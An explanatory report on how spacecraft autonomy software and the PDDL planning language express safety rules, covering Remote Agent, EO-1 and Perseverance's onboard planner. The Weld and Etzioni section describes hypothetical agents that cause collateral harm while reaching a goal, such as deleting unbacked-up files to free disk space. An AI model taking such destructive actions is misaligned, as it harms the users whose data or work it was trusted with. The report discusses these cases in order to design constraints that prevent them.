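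The printed version may have been a simplification, since Bernard and colleagues list "do not take MICAS images while thrusting" among the rules in the model (MICAS was the camera). Even without that rule, other conditions would have prevented most conflicts, because thrusting and photography each require the spacecraft to point in a particular direction, and the attitude timeline can hold only one direction at a time. But if the two directions were the same, the printed compatibilities would have allowed a picture during thrust. A reader who knew the rule could easily miss that the printed version omits it.

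### What flexible timing left to the executive

A traditional command sequence gives every step a fixed time. If engineers allow too little time, a small delay ruins the sequence, and if they allow too much, the spacecraft wastes time waiting. Remote Agent's plans instead specified time ranges and relations between activities, so the start of one activity could depend on the end of another.

The executive ran one process for each timeline and began the next interval once the previous one had finished and the other conditions held. In the camera-cover plan, it would wait for confirmation that the cover had closed and then start the firing, whether that was at second 24 or second 29. Each decision narrowed the ranges for later activities, and the executive had to recalculate them quickly enough to keep up with events. The planner therefore simplified the network of time constraints before handing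 over a plan.

The team also left some rules out of the planner's model because they depended on facts that would be known only during the flight. For example, the attitude-control system had to switch to a mode that steered with the ion engine soon after the engine started producing thrust, but nobody could predict exactly how long the engine would take to start. The executive applied this rule because it could wait for the engine's confirmation. The planner could also schedule more periods of thrust than the spacecraft might need, and the executive would skip the rest once the engine had delivered enough.

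When a device failed, the executive tried again or requested a repair from Livingstone that would not disturb other activities. This could be difficult because repairing one device could break a constraint on another. On Deep Space 1, for example, one electronics board controlled the swivelling mounts of both the engine and the solar panels, so resetting the board to fix an engine problem meant briefly losing control of the panels.

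If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into standby and requested a new plan that took the failure into account. Standby was Remote Agent's safe state, but Muscettola and colleagues point out that a spacecraft that entered it during a comet encounter would lose all its observations, because the comet would be out of sight before the new plan was ready. In the flight experiment the planner needed 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan.

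### The flight in May 1999

The team first prepared a 12-hour scenario, with a plan made on the ground, and a six-day scenario in which Remote Agent would plan for itself. In March 1999 the managers of Deep Space 1 newly limited Remote Agent to about 12 hours of thrusting in total and barred it from switching off the camera, because they were worried about thermal effects. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one.

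Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* how the new scenario met the camera restriction. The six-day scenario already included a simulated fault in which the camera's power switch stuck in the "on" position. The team kept this fault active for the entire two days, so Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. This method was quick and effective, but it enforced a real constraint by giving Remote Agent false information about a switch, and the constraint did not appear in the planner's compatibilities.

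An unrelated spacecraft fault on 6 May used up part of the time set aside for the experiment, and the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour rehearsal. Remote Agent took control on 17 May. Its planner produced a first plan but backtracked more than in a rehearsal the day before, which alarmed the team. They later found that the spacecraft's file of target asteroids differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

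Over the following hours Remote Agent made a new plan in response to the "stuck" camera switch, turned towards asteroids, took pictures and started the ion engine. On the morning of 18 May the team noticed that it had not shut the engine down on schedule. The plan included the shutdown, but the executive, which should have carried it out, had stopped. Two of its processes were each waiting for the other, a fault known as a deadlock. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team ended the run after gathering information about the problem. The team estimated that Remote Agent had met 70 per cent of its objectives.

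The team wrote a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it overnight in about ten hours. The managers approved the scenario but refused to install a fix for the deadlock, because nobody had tested the fix enough. The second run took place on 21 May. A message about the engine was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, which made Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state wrong, but the error was harmless. Remote Agent completed the scenario and so met all of its objectives.

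The team simulated faults by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings. Besides the stuck switch, the scenarios included a device that stopped communicating, which Remote Agent could fix with a reset, and a thruster valve stuck shut. Livingstone could narrow the stuck valve to two candidates but could not identify which one had failed. It could still recommend a way of steering that would work in either case.

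Meeting "all of its objectives" required only one successful demonstration of each ability, such as making a plan on board, rejecting a low-priority goal that did not fit, and making a new plan after a failure. The flight showed that a search program could run a spacecraft under written operating rules for about a day in all, with a small set of activities and faults that the team had chosen. It was too short to show how often the rules would prove wrong or incomplete on a long mission, and the planner's good record is not evidence about rules missing from its model.

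### The labour of writing the model

The planner's model was small. According to Bernard and colleagues' summary, it had 18 timelines and 48 compatibilities, many of which described how devices worked or how Remote Agent organised its own planning. The team modelled only the parts of the spacecraft that the experiment used: the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude, and some of the power and data systems. Livingstone's model left out failures of the main power lines, which the team considered too unlikely and too disastrous to be worth diagnosing.

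Transferring spacecraft engineers' knowledge into the models still took a great deal of work. Smith, Rajan and Muscettola (1997), in *Knowledge acquisition for the onboard planner of an autonomous spacecraft*, judged the planning framework adequate for Deep Space 1 but saw a need for better methods and tools for acquiring and checking the knowledge in the models. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues called knowledge acquisition a common bottleneck and concluded that spacecraft engineers should write the models themselves, in simpler languages.

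The team made the problem worse by having separate groups write the models for the planner, the executive and Livingstone. Anyone who wanted to know how Remote Agent operated the camera had to ask three people, and different parts of a model could rest on conflicting, unwritten assumptions. Bernard and colleagues recommend making one group responsible for everything about a given subsystem and having systems engineers handle constraints that affect the whole spacecraft, such as power sharing.

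Writing the goals was also hard. Only one or two people on the team could do it, and Bernard and colleagues call it a "black art". The team had wanted to keep the shortcuts that guided the search separate from the model, so that spacecraft engineers could read the rules without learning how the search worked. But some logically correct rules made the search so slow that the team had to build hints into the model. Jónsson and colleagues report that this made the model fragile, and that the planner could fail to find a plan in time when the scenario changed.

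The team expected the written models to be easy to change. A compatibility is only a few lines long, and most of the models stayed valid as engineers learned more about the spacecraft. But any change could interact with other rules in unexpected ways, so each one required a new round of tests. Near the flight the team had no time for these tests, so it could not encode late changes to the spacecraft's requirements and procedures.

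In some of these cases the team left the model unchanged and adopted an ordinary flight rule to keep the troublesome situation from arising. People on the ground then had to remember and apply a constraint that was missing from the planner's model. Bernard and colleagues also found it difficult to specify the limits within which Remote Agent was sure to act correctly, because no method existed for predicting its behaviour in new situations. Building planning models was still a research problem in 2022, when *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues) presented tools under development for it at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

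## What can the planning language PDDL say about safety?

Remote Agent's engineers wrote their constraints in a language built for one planner. Most planning researchers use PDDL, because many planners can read it. PDDL's first construct for safety grew out of a proposal in *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

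Weld and Etzioni pointed out that a machine can reach its goal and still do damage on the way. In one of their examples, a road-repair robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

### Protecting a condition, or putting it back

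They proposed two constraints that a user could give a planner alongside its goal. `dont-disturb` protects a condition throughout the plan, while `restore` requires the planner to clean up by the end. In the definitions below, *W*₀ is the state of the world at the start, *W*ⱼ is the state after the *j*th of *n* actions, *G* is the goal, and *X* ⊨ *C* means that *C* follows from *X*.

| Constraint | A plan satisfies it if |
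|---|---|
| `dont-disturb(C)` | for every *j* from 1 to *n*: if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C* |
| `restore(C)` | if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C* or *G* ⊨ not *C* |

A condition can contain a variable, such as *f* for any file, and the definition then applies to each file separately.

Both definitions use the starting state as a baseline. If a user asks the agent to keep all files private and one file is already public, the agent does not have to make it private. `dont-disturb` constraints also can never contradict one another, because an empty plan changes nothing and so satisfies all of them. For constraints that must hold whatever the starting state, no general method can determine whether a set of them is consistent.

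`dont-disturb` takes priority over the goal, so the agent must refuse a request that it can carry out only by destroying protected files. The goal takes priority over `restore`. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards, unless the user asked for decompressed files.

The formal exception is narrower than Weld and Etzioni intended. It covers a goal that directly contradicts the protected condition, but not a goal that the agent can reach only by leaving a mess. In practice, their planning method handles the second case by finding a safe plan for the goal, then adding clean-up tasks and abandoning any that prove impossible. Because it chooses the main plan before adding these tasks, it can miss another plan that would have left no mess.

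### Four responses to a threat

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions one at a time. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. In their example, the constraint requires every file to either still exist or have a copy on tape. To free disk space, the planner could delete `paper.tex`. This would break the constraint if `paper.tex` is not on tape, so the planner must choose one of four responses.

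| Response | When the planner can use it | Deleting `paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action destroys nothing protected | Unavailable, because the file existed at the start |
| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition, and the planner can keep that condition false | Unavailable, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make another part of the constraint true | Copy the file to tape first |
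| Refuse | Always | Leave the file alone and look for space elsewhere |

The camera cover from the earlier example could illustrate confronting. Suppose that in the domain model, firing the thrusters dirties the lens when the cover is open, and the user protects the condition "the lens is clean". The planner can still fire the thrusters if it adds the goal of having the cover closed at that moment.

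Each check is quick, and the time it takes grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraints. The overall impact on planning time is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to search, but the planner may need to find a longer plan, or may search forever if no safe plan exists.

Weld and Etzioni also rejected two approaches that could express more, because both would have made planning too slow. If users gave every outcome a numerical value, the planner would have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one. A general logic of time would have let users state almost any constraint, but planners of the day were too slow to use it.

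### Assumptions and open problems

Like classical planning generally, the method assumes that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the relevant starting state, that nothing else changes the world while the agent works, and that each action happens in a single step with completely predictable effects. If a camera cover jams halfway, the last assumption fails, and a plan that satisfied `dont-disturb` in the model might dirty the lens.

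Weld and Etzioni ended with a list of problems they had not solved:

- **Resources.** Some goals legitimately use things up, and neither constraint limits how much. A rule to use as little as possible might require the planner to compare every plan that reaches the goal.
- **Inaction.** An agent could try to stop other people from causing harm, or tidy up after them. But it does not know their goals, so it might clear away work that somebody has not finished. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing its job.
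- **Trade-offs.** With a strict order of priority, a user cannot accept a little damage for a large benefit.

They also asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm, which is hard to define.

### The safety field of 1998

Ghallab, Weld and six others wrote the original PDDL manual. They gave a domain an optional field called `:safety` and reused the tape-backup example. They also kept the starting state as a baseline, so a planner need not repair a condition that was false at the start.

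But the manual defines safety constraints in two incompatible ways. It first describes them as background goals that a plan must satisfy "throughout the planning process". Under its second definition, a plan is acceptable if none of the constraints is false at the end, and a violated constraint "must become true again by the end". The second definition is much closer to `restore` than to `dont-disturb`.

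The camera rule shows the difference. In PDDL it might look like this:

```
(:safety (or (not (firing)) (cover-closed)))
```

Suppose the planner produces the following plan:

| Action | Thrusters afterwards | Cover afterwards | Is the condition true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | idle | closed | yes |
| Open the cover | idle | open | yes |
| Start firing | firing | open | **no** |
| Stop firing | idle | open | yes |
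| Close the cover | idle | closed | yes |

The plan passes the manual's test because the condition is true at the end, even though the exhaust has dirtied the lens by then. `dont-disturb` rejects the plan at the second action because the condition was true at the start and has become false.

The tape-backup example avoids this problem because a deleted file stays deleted, so a plan that destroys the only copy still violates the constraint at the end. The camera rule protects the lens indirectly, by forbidding a combination that may last only a few seconds. A modeller could make `:safety` work here by protecting "the lens is clean" and adding to the model that exhaust dirties an uncovered lens. If no action cleans the lens, the violation would then last until the end of the plan. But the modeller would have to describe how the harm happens, which engineers often avoid by writing a simpler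 rule about valves and covers.

The `:safety` field lasted for only one planning competition. PDDL was the language of a regular contest between planners, and *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000) set out the parts needed for the second contest: basic actions, a richer form of action with conditional effects, and types for objects. According to *PDDL papers*, a history on the website of ICAPS, the field's main conference, many of the omitted features had not been used in the 1998 competition. The page gives safety constraints as an example and does not mention any fault in their definition.

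All later versions of PDDL built on this subset, so the omission lasted. Numerical variables were dropped at the same time and restored in 2002, but constraints on the course of a plan were not restored until 2005.

In the meantime, a modeller had to turn the camera rule into preconditions, which are facts that must be true before an action. "Start firing" would require a closed cover, and "open the cover" would require idle thrusters. The rule itself did not appear in the file. If a colleague later added a "trim attitude" action that also fires the thrusters, the planner could use it with the cover open unless the colleague remembered to copy the precondition.

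### Conditions that last as long as an action

Actions in the 2000 subset were instantaneous. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, added actions with a duration. A modeller could now require a condition at the start of an action, at its end, or "over all" of the time between. The camera rule becomes:

```
(:durative-action fire-thrusters
  :parameters ()
  :duration (= ?duration 15)
  :condition (and (at start (cover-closed))
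                  (over all (cover-closed))
                  (at end   (cover-closed)))
  :effect (and (at start (firing))
               (at end   (not (firing)))
               (at end   (burn-done))))
```

The rule needs three lines because "over all" excludes the start and end of the action. Fox and Long chose this meaning for cases such as loading a truck, which must stay in place during loading but may drive off at the instant loading finishes. If a modeller wrote only the "over all" line for the thrusters, the planner could start a firing at the instant the cover finished closing and begin opening the cover at the instant the firing ended.

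Unlike simple preconditions, this version needs no condition about the thrusters on the action that opens the cover, because any plan that opens the cover during a firing breaks the "over all" condition and is invalid. But the rule applies to only one action, so the planner could still use "trim attitude" with the cover open.

Exhaust that lingers after a firing is also a problem, because an "at end" condition stops applying once the action is over. A modeller could write the firing as lasting ten seconds longer than it does, but the model would then misstate when the thrusters are on.

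### Objections from NASA's planners

Planning researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had run into the same difficulty with real spacecraft cameras. In *The Loyal Opposition Comments on Plan Domain Description Languages*, Frank, Golden and Jónsson described a satellite that must hold still from five seconds before a 24-second exposure until five seconds after it. Jónsson had also worked on Remote Agent's planner.

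PDDL 2.1 had no direct way to require that a picture be taken during a period of stability, with a five-second margin on each side. Frank and colleagues had to invent two extra actions, "stabilize before" and "stabilize after", and even then could not force the planner to run these and the picture-taking action back to back. In a notation like Remote Agent's, they could state the requirement in one line.

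They had three other main objections:

- **Events outside the planner's control.** A spacecraft can talk to Earth only at certain times. In PDDL 2.1 a modeller had to write those times into the communication action itself and rewrite it for every new schedule. If the planner chose a wrong time, the action still went ahead and used up time, though no link was open.
- **Quantities that change gradually.** Suppose an aircraft has 5 units of fuel, burns 1 unit a minute, and takes 10 minutes to receive 20 more in flight. If the model adds the new fuel only when refuelling ends, the aircraft runs dry after five minutes, and the planner rejects a plan that would have worked. PDDL 2.1 also offered continuous change, but Frank and colleagues found its rules complex and too restrictive.
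- **New objects.** PDDL required a full list of objects before planning began. A command that unpacks an archive creates as many files as the archive contains, and the modeller may not know how many that is.

The last objection concerns safety as well as convenience. A rule about backing up files, such as Weld and Etzioni's, should also protect files the agent creates later.

Fox and Long had already defended some of these choices. They limited numbers and objects partly because many planners list every possible action before they start searching, which they can do only if the list is finite. More generally, they wanted a common standard, because planners built for real applications came with their own modelling conventions and "black arts" that kept other researchers from reproducing their results. The language also had to be simple enough for competitors to use, because otherwise no one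 would have entered the competition.

Frank and colleagues agreed that PDDL had made fair comparisons possible. They also acknowledged drawbacks in their own approach. PDDL assumes that a fact stays true until something changes it, whereas their modellers had to specify what could follow each state and pass values such as the fuel level from one state to the next. They wanted a small set of shared concepts from which people could build languages for different purposes, rather than another universal language to replace PDDL.

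The dispute went beyond one NASA team, and the journal that published PDDL 2.1 printed five commentaries on it, one titled "Imperfect Match". Later versions of PDDL addressed some of the objections. One addition listed by ICAPS, "timed initial literals" (2004), lets a modeller state when a communication window opens and closes. The PDDL+ extension (2006) introduced processes that run by themselves, such as a tank filling.

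The most important difference for the camera rule is that Remote Agent's language attaches it to the state "thrusters firing", while PDDL 2.1 attaches it to one named action. In Remote Agent, the rule therefore applies to every activity that puts the thrusters in that state.

### Constraints on the whole plan

PDDL3 removed this weakness by introducing trajectory constraints, which apply to the entire sequence of states that a plan passes through (Gerevini and Long, 2005, *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*). A modeller can put them in the problem file, for a single task, or in the domain file, for every task. Gerevini and Long suggested the domain file for "safety conditions, or operating conditions", such as legal requirements, which every plan must respect even though they are not physical limits.

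The table gives four of the constraints, where φ and ψ stand for any conditions on a state.

| Constraint | What must be true | Camera example |
|---|---|---|
| `(always φ)` | φ holds in every state, including the first and last | The thrusters never fire unless the cover is closed |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | Whenever φ holds, ψ has held in some earlier state | The spacecraft checks the cover before it first fires the thrusters |
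| `(within t φ)` | φ holds at least once, no later than time *t* | The firing starts within the first minute |
| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | Whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or at most *t* later | The cover never stays open for longer than two minutes |

`sometime-before` is weaker than it may look. A single check of the cover satisfies it for all later firings, even if the cover opens in between. The main safety rule therefore needs `always`:

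```
(:constraints
  (always (imply (firing) (cover-closed))))
```

This constraint rejects the plan that was valid under the 1998 manual, because the condition is false in one of the plan's states. It also covers "trim attitude" without further work, provided that the new action's effects include the fact `firing`. The constraint does not apply if the colleague invents a separate fact, `trimming`, or models the trim as an instantaneous action that is not reflected in any state. Gerevini and Long saw value in constraints that mention actions directly, but left them out of this version.

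| Encoding | Where the rule appears | If someone adds "trim attitude" |
|---|---|---|
| `:safety` (1998) | Once | Applies if the action sets `firing`, but only the end of the plan counts |
| Preconditions (2000) | In each thruster action and each action that opens the cover | No protection until someone copies the rule |
| "Over all" (PDDL 2.1) | In each thruster action | No protection until someone copies the rule |
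| `always` (PDDL 3) | Once | Full protection if the action sets `firing` |

PDDL 3 still had no direct way to require that the cover stay closed for ten seconds after a firing. Gerevini and Long proposed `persist` as a future operator for conditions that must last a minimum time once they become true.

`always` also differs from `dont-disturb` when a plan starts in a bad state. Suppose the thrusters are already firing with the cover open when the planner begins. `always` includes the starting state, so no plan can satisfy it, not even one that shuts the thrusters off at once. `dont-disturb` does not protect a condition that was false at the start, so the planner may stop the thrusters and later fire them again with the cover open. An engineer would want the planner to end the violation and then keep to the rule. For this one problem, the modeller could use another PDDL 3 constraint, `at-most-once`,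 to stop the forbidden combination from recurring.

### Putting a price on a violation

Weld and Etzioni had asked how a planner could make trade-offs. PDDL 3 offers preferences, which are constraints that a plan may break at a cost. The modeller names a preference and gives it a weight in the formula by which the planner compares plans:

```
(:constraints
  (preference clean-lens
    (always (imply (firing) (cover-closed)))))
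(:metric minimize
  (+ total-time (* 1000 (is-violated clean-lens))))
```

If the cover jams open and the spacecraft must fire its thrusters to keep contact with Earth, the planner can now find a plan, though the plan dirties the lens and incurs a penalty of 1,000. In effect, the modeller has approved a waiver in advance and set the penalty for using it, without knowing the circumstances in which the planner will use it. Even with a working cover, the planner would dirty the lens if obeying the rule made the plan more than 1,000 seconds longer.

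Gerevini and Long acknowledged that weights can be hard to choose. To give a rule absolute priority, its weight must exceed any possible saving in time or fuel, and the modeller may not know how large that saving can be. They suggested replacing total time *T* with 1 − 1/*T*, which never reaches 1. As long as every plan lasts at least one unit of time, a penalty of 1 then outweighs any difference in duration.

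`is-violated` also counts a broken preference of this kind only once, so after the first firing with the cover open, further firings add no penalty. A preference attached to an action's precondition does count each time, but the modeller must again copy it into every thruster action. The grammar in Gerevini and Long's *BNF Description of PDDL3.0* (2005) also allows preferences about the whole plan only in the problem file, so a modeller cannot write one into the domain that applies to every task.

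A planner can avoid trading safety against other goals by using preferences only for matters that don't affect safety. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) describes a planner that orders updates to a system's configuration. It treats an order of updates as a preference, with a penalty for breaking it, only where breaking it does not affect the safety of the migration.

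### How well planners handle the constraints

Many planners do not support trajectory constraints directly, so researchers write compilers that translate a problem with constraints into an equivalent one without them. In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025), one of the compilers works out what must be true before an action for each `always` constraint to hold afterwards, then adds that condition to the action's preconditions.

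For the camera rule, the method works as follows:

1. "Start firing" makes `firing` true and leaves the cover alone. The rule will hold afterwards only if the cover is closed, so the compiler adds `cover-closed` as a precondition.
2. "Open the cover" makes `cover-closed` false. The rule will hold afterwards only if the thrusters are idle, so the compiler adds `not firing`.
3. "Trim attitude" also makes `firing` true, so it gets the same precondition as "start firing".

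The first two are the preconditions that modellers had to write by hand after 2000. The compiler derives them from a single statement of the rule. If someone adds the new action and runs the compiler again, it derives the third as well.

Mantenoglou and colleagues tested two new compilers on 280 problems based on the seven domains of the 2023 planning competition. An existing planner then had 30 minutes to solve each translated problem. It solved 246 with one new compiler, 238 with the other, and 245 with TCORE, the leading earlier compiler.

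The new compilers' clearest advantage was their smaller output. TCORE writes a separate copy of an action for every combination of objects, which produced about 21,000 actions per problem on average and 411,000 in the largest case. The new compilers produced seven or eight actions, few enough for a person to read and debug. TCORE still performed best on a separate set of problems with hundreds of constraints, as many as a large system's rule book might contain.

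These figures measure how well planners find plans under constraints, not whether the constraints improve safety. A program generated the constraints to make the best solution to each problem harder to reach. Researchers have started giving PDDL 3 constraints to language models, as in *LexiCon* (2025) and *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025).

Work in robotics partly addresses the NASA planners' complaint about new objects. A robot arm's planner generates grasps, positions and paths during planning, so it cannot list them all beforehand, and earlier compilers did not work with such planners. Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, solved this with a fact called `Valid`, which is true when the plan begins. Any action that breaks a constraint deletes `Valid`, no action can restore it, and the goal requires it. A single violation therefore makes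 the goal unreachable, whereas under the 1998 manual's test a plan could break a rule and recover.

Zaman and Neary demonstrated the method in three simulated or physical robot planning environments, where an ordinary planner followed rules such as moving a white block before a red one. Their constraints apply to facts about the task, such as which block the robot has moved, not directly to the geometric facts that the planner generates. A rule about distance or speed would therefore cover only what the modeller had already expressed as a fact about the task.

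## How have later spacecraft kept their own plans within the rules?

NASA's later planning systems used their own modelling languages rather than PDDL, and they ran for months or years, whereas Remote Agent ran for about a day. In January 2004 the Autonomous Sciencecraft software began commanding science observations on Earth Observing One (EO-1), a satellite in low Earth orbit. It looked for events such as eruptions and floods in the satellite's images and scheduled follow-up pictures. Ground stations could reach the satellite only about eight times a day, for ten minutes each time, so the software had to stay within the rules unsupervised for most of the day.

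### Four guards against each hazard

Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, describe how the developers chose its safeguards. Experts on each part of the satellite studied the commands that the software could send and listed the damage it might do. The team then looked for a safeguard against each hazard at four levels: the ground operators, the planner, the executive (which turned plans into commands) and the fault protection in the satellite's original flight software. According to Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, the team built every safeguard that it could add with reasonable effort. Two of the hazards were:

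| | An instrument overheats because it stays on too long | An instrument is exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough | Check where the satellite points while the instrument covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" as a pair, within the time limit | Schedules turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Times the instrument and switches it off if it exceeds the limit | Refuses to start a turn while a cover is open |
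| Fault protection | Shuts the instrument down if it stays on too long | Puts the satellite into safe mode if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

The time limit was 19 minutes for one imaging instrument and 60 for the other.

These guards overlap but use different information. The planner used predictions to look ahead over several orbits. The executive received fresh readings four times a second but generally made no predictions. If the "off" command fails, the planner's pairing rule can provide no further protection, but the executive's timer still works.

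The planner and the executive also applied a stricter rule about the Sun than the hazard required. The rule was "no turns with an open cover", which is easy to check, although many such turns would never bring the Sun into view. Only the fault protection tested for the actual hazard, and the team did not want to depend on that test because nobody could be sure that the fault protection covered every hazardous situation.

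To keep the planner and the executive consistent, the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. For example, the data recorder could hold only 63 files, so the planner reserved files for each recording, and a generated check stopped a recording from starting if it would exceed that limit.

A generated check also copies any mistake in the model. In an example from Cichy and colleagues, a comment says that an instrument's cover must be open during calibration, but the constraint below it and the generated check both require the cover to be "closed". This may be a slip in the printed example or a quirk in the satellite's names for its states, but if the condition were wrong, the generated check would not reveal it.

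For testing, the team therefore wrote a separate safety monitor without using either model. It read the actual commands and reported any that broke a constraint. The monitor could catch a constraint that someone had encoded badly, but not one that the experts had left off their list, because it worked from the same list.

### Constraints that were too strict

Tran and colleagues report that errors in the models were the most common cause of trouble in flight. In July 2004 the satellite failed to start sending its stored images to a ground station. In the executive's model, the radio could be switched on only if its voltage and current were at the right level, but those readings become valid only once the radio is on. The mistake had not shown up in simulation because the simulator always returned the levels of a working radio.

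Operators started the transmission by hand. Meanwhile, another constraint had protected the images by preventing the executive from clearing the recorder until a transmission had succeeded. The team fixed the fault by deleting the voltage constraint.

In January 2005 the planner dropped a scheduled radio contact. Operators had earlier held an extra contact and switched the radio on themselves. The planner's model allowed the radio to be switched on only if it was off, and off only if it was on. With the radio already on, the plan to switch it on for the next contact broke that rule, so the planner deleted the contact. The operators later switched the radio off, but the planner did not restore the contact because there was too little time left. The team deleted this constraint as well, after deciding that the satellite would be no less safe without it.

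The team noticed both constraints because they blocked harmless actions. A missing or overly loose constraint may cause no visible trouble until the hazard arises, so a list of in-flight anomalies is likely to contain more overly strict constraints than missing or loose ones.

### Plans that people kept editing

The twin Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, relied on people on Earth to plan each day's activities with a program called MAPGEN. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes MAPGEN as a version of an existing activity-planning tool, with NASA Ames's Europa2 constraint planner underneath. People entered the constraints through a separate editor.

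Europa grew out of the redesigned Remote Agent planner, but MAPGEN used it to support human planners. When someone moved an activity on the screen, the program shifted others as needed to keep the plan within its constraints. This division of labour suited a mission where many plans obeyed the rules and scientists had to choose between them. The model left out much of what made one valid plan better than another, so people kept editing the plans.

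In 2007 engineers proposed running two programs on the rovers. The mission approved AEGIS, which would choose rocks for closer study, but turned down CASPER, the planner from EO-1. Engineers also considered an onboard scheduler for the next rover, Curiosity, but did not include it. Mars rovers therefore kept following schedules from Earth until 2023.

### What Perseverance's planner may decide

Those fixed schedules wasted much of a rover's time and energy because engineers allowed generous margins for delays, cold and low battery charge. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that Curiosity's activities came in 28 per cent under their predictions on average.

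The Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, has used an onboard planner since 5 October 2023. Operators still choose the activities and their priorities. They also set the period when each activity may run, the order in which some must happen, and limits on battery charge and power. Within those limits, the planner decides when activities start, when the rover sleeps and when its heaters run. The planner's first version kept activities in a fixed order. The second could reorder them where operators allowed it, and add optional ones if time and energy remained.

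The planner schedules activities in order of priority, placing each where it satisfies the constraints and never revising an earlier choice. It therefore leaves out any activity that does not fit and can miss a schedule that a fuller search would have found. Parjan and Gaines explain that the team accepted these limits to save computing time, because the planner shares a 133 MHz processor with the rest of the flight software. The planner makes a new schedule whenever an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected.

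Small differences in the wording of a constraint can change what the rover does. Suppose a picture should follow a drive, but the planner cannot fit the drive into the schedule. If the picture requires the drive to have "finished", the rover skips the picture too. If the condition is "finished or not scheduled", the rover takes the picture from its current position. Operators can also require that the drive "completed with success", so that the rover does not take the picture after a failed drive.

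The software also treats a condition as false, even a negative one, if it mentions an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the two before it. If operators write "start B only if X has not been scheduled" and X does not exist, B does not start. Under PDDL's usual convention, a missing fact is false and its negation is true, so B would start. The rover's rule makes a typing mistake more likely to block an activity than to allow one.

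### Where the safety margins went

The planner reduced the need for margins based on predictions, because the rover can act on its measured temperature and battery charge. For example, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025), operators planning a drive must keep the forecast battery charge above 40 per cent, which limits how much time they can give the drive. The actual charge is usually higher than forecast, so they can now allow a longer drive and include commands that end it if the charge falls too low.

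Heating still needs a margin set on Earth. The rover must warm its motors and instruments before using them, and on a cold day heating can take so long that an activity misses its permitted period. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a remedy for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The ground software adds an artificial "helper" activity 20 minutes earlier, which makes the planner wake the rover and start the heaters sooner. Remote Agent's team had used a similar trick to keep the camera on, simulating a stuck switch. In both cases, a reader of the plan would see an invented item instead of the real constraint.

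### Two years of results

Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. In that time the rover drove 17.4 km and collected eight rock cores. Over the last 300 or so of those days it completed 96 per cent of the optional activities, which added about 7.7 per cent to the planned work. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the overall gain in science productivity at more than 10 per cent.

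Before the planner entered service, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) forecast up to 20 per cent less energy use and 25 per cent fewer days for some kinds of science campaign. The later figures measure different things, so they neither confirm nor refute that forecast. In the planner's first months, the rover had to discard about a fifth of the energy it saved because its battery had reached its charge limit. Optional activities were partly meant to use this surplus.

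Waldram counted 25 incident reports connected with the new system between October 2023 and March 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Engineers caught most of the problems on the ground. Six reports concerned failed activities, and errors in the heating data caused more than half of these. In one incident the rover rejected a whole plan file after operators activated it in an unusual way, which exposed a flaw in the software.

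The team kept using the planner after these incidents and returned to fixed schedules only for special cases, such as software updates and the weeks when the Sun blocks communication with Mars. The figures come from people who built or operate the system, and they cover a rover that also has conventional fault protection. They are good evidence that the combination works in daily use, but not of how safe the planner would be without the other layers.

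### What people kept

The rules written into the models on EO-1 and Perseverance mostly concern time, order, temperature, power and the state of devices, all of which a spacecraft can measure or count. But Hazelrig and colleagues report that when Perseverance landed, software could automatically check about 60 of its roughly 800 flight rules. Individual teams checked the others largely by hand. The mission may have automated more since then, and some of the remaining rules may have been a low priority, so the figure does not show how many rules a program could never check.

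People also handled waivers, using software to track the requests. The planner also led to new rules for operators. Testing before its release turned up 57 anomalies. Engineers corrected the software for some and adopted workarounds for others, such as a new flight rule for operators. Other restrictions kept the planner's task simple. Heating the wheels, for instance, is much easier to manage if operators agree never to send the rover on a blind drive at midnight.

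Preferences were harder to give the planner than limits. Waldram lists the feature for stating an activity's preferred time among those that the team will leave switched off, because the benefit did not justify the work of testing and supporting it. The planner usually starts an activity as early as its limits allow, even if waiting would save energy, so an operator who would prefer a later time must make that preference a firm limit. Hazelrig and colleagues say that users already knew what they wanted, but it was hard to get them to state it at the start.

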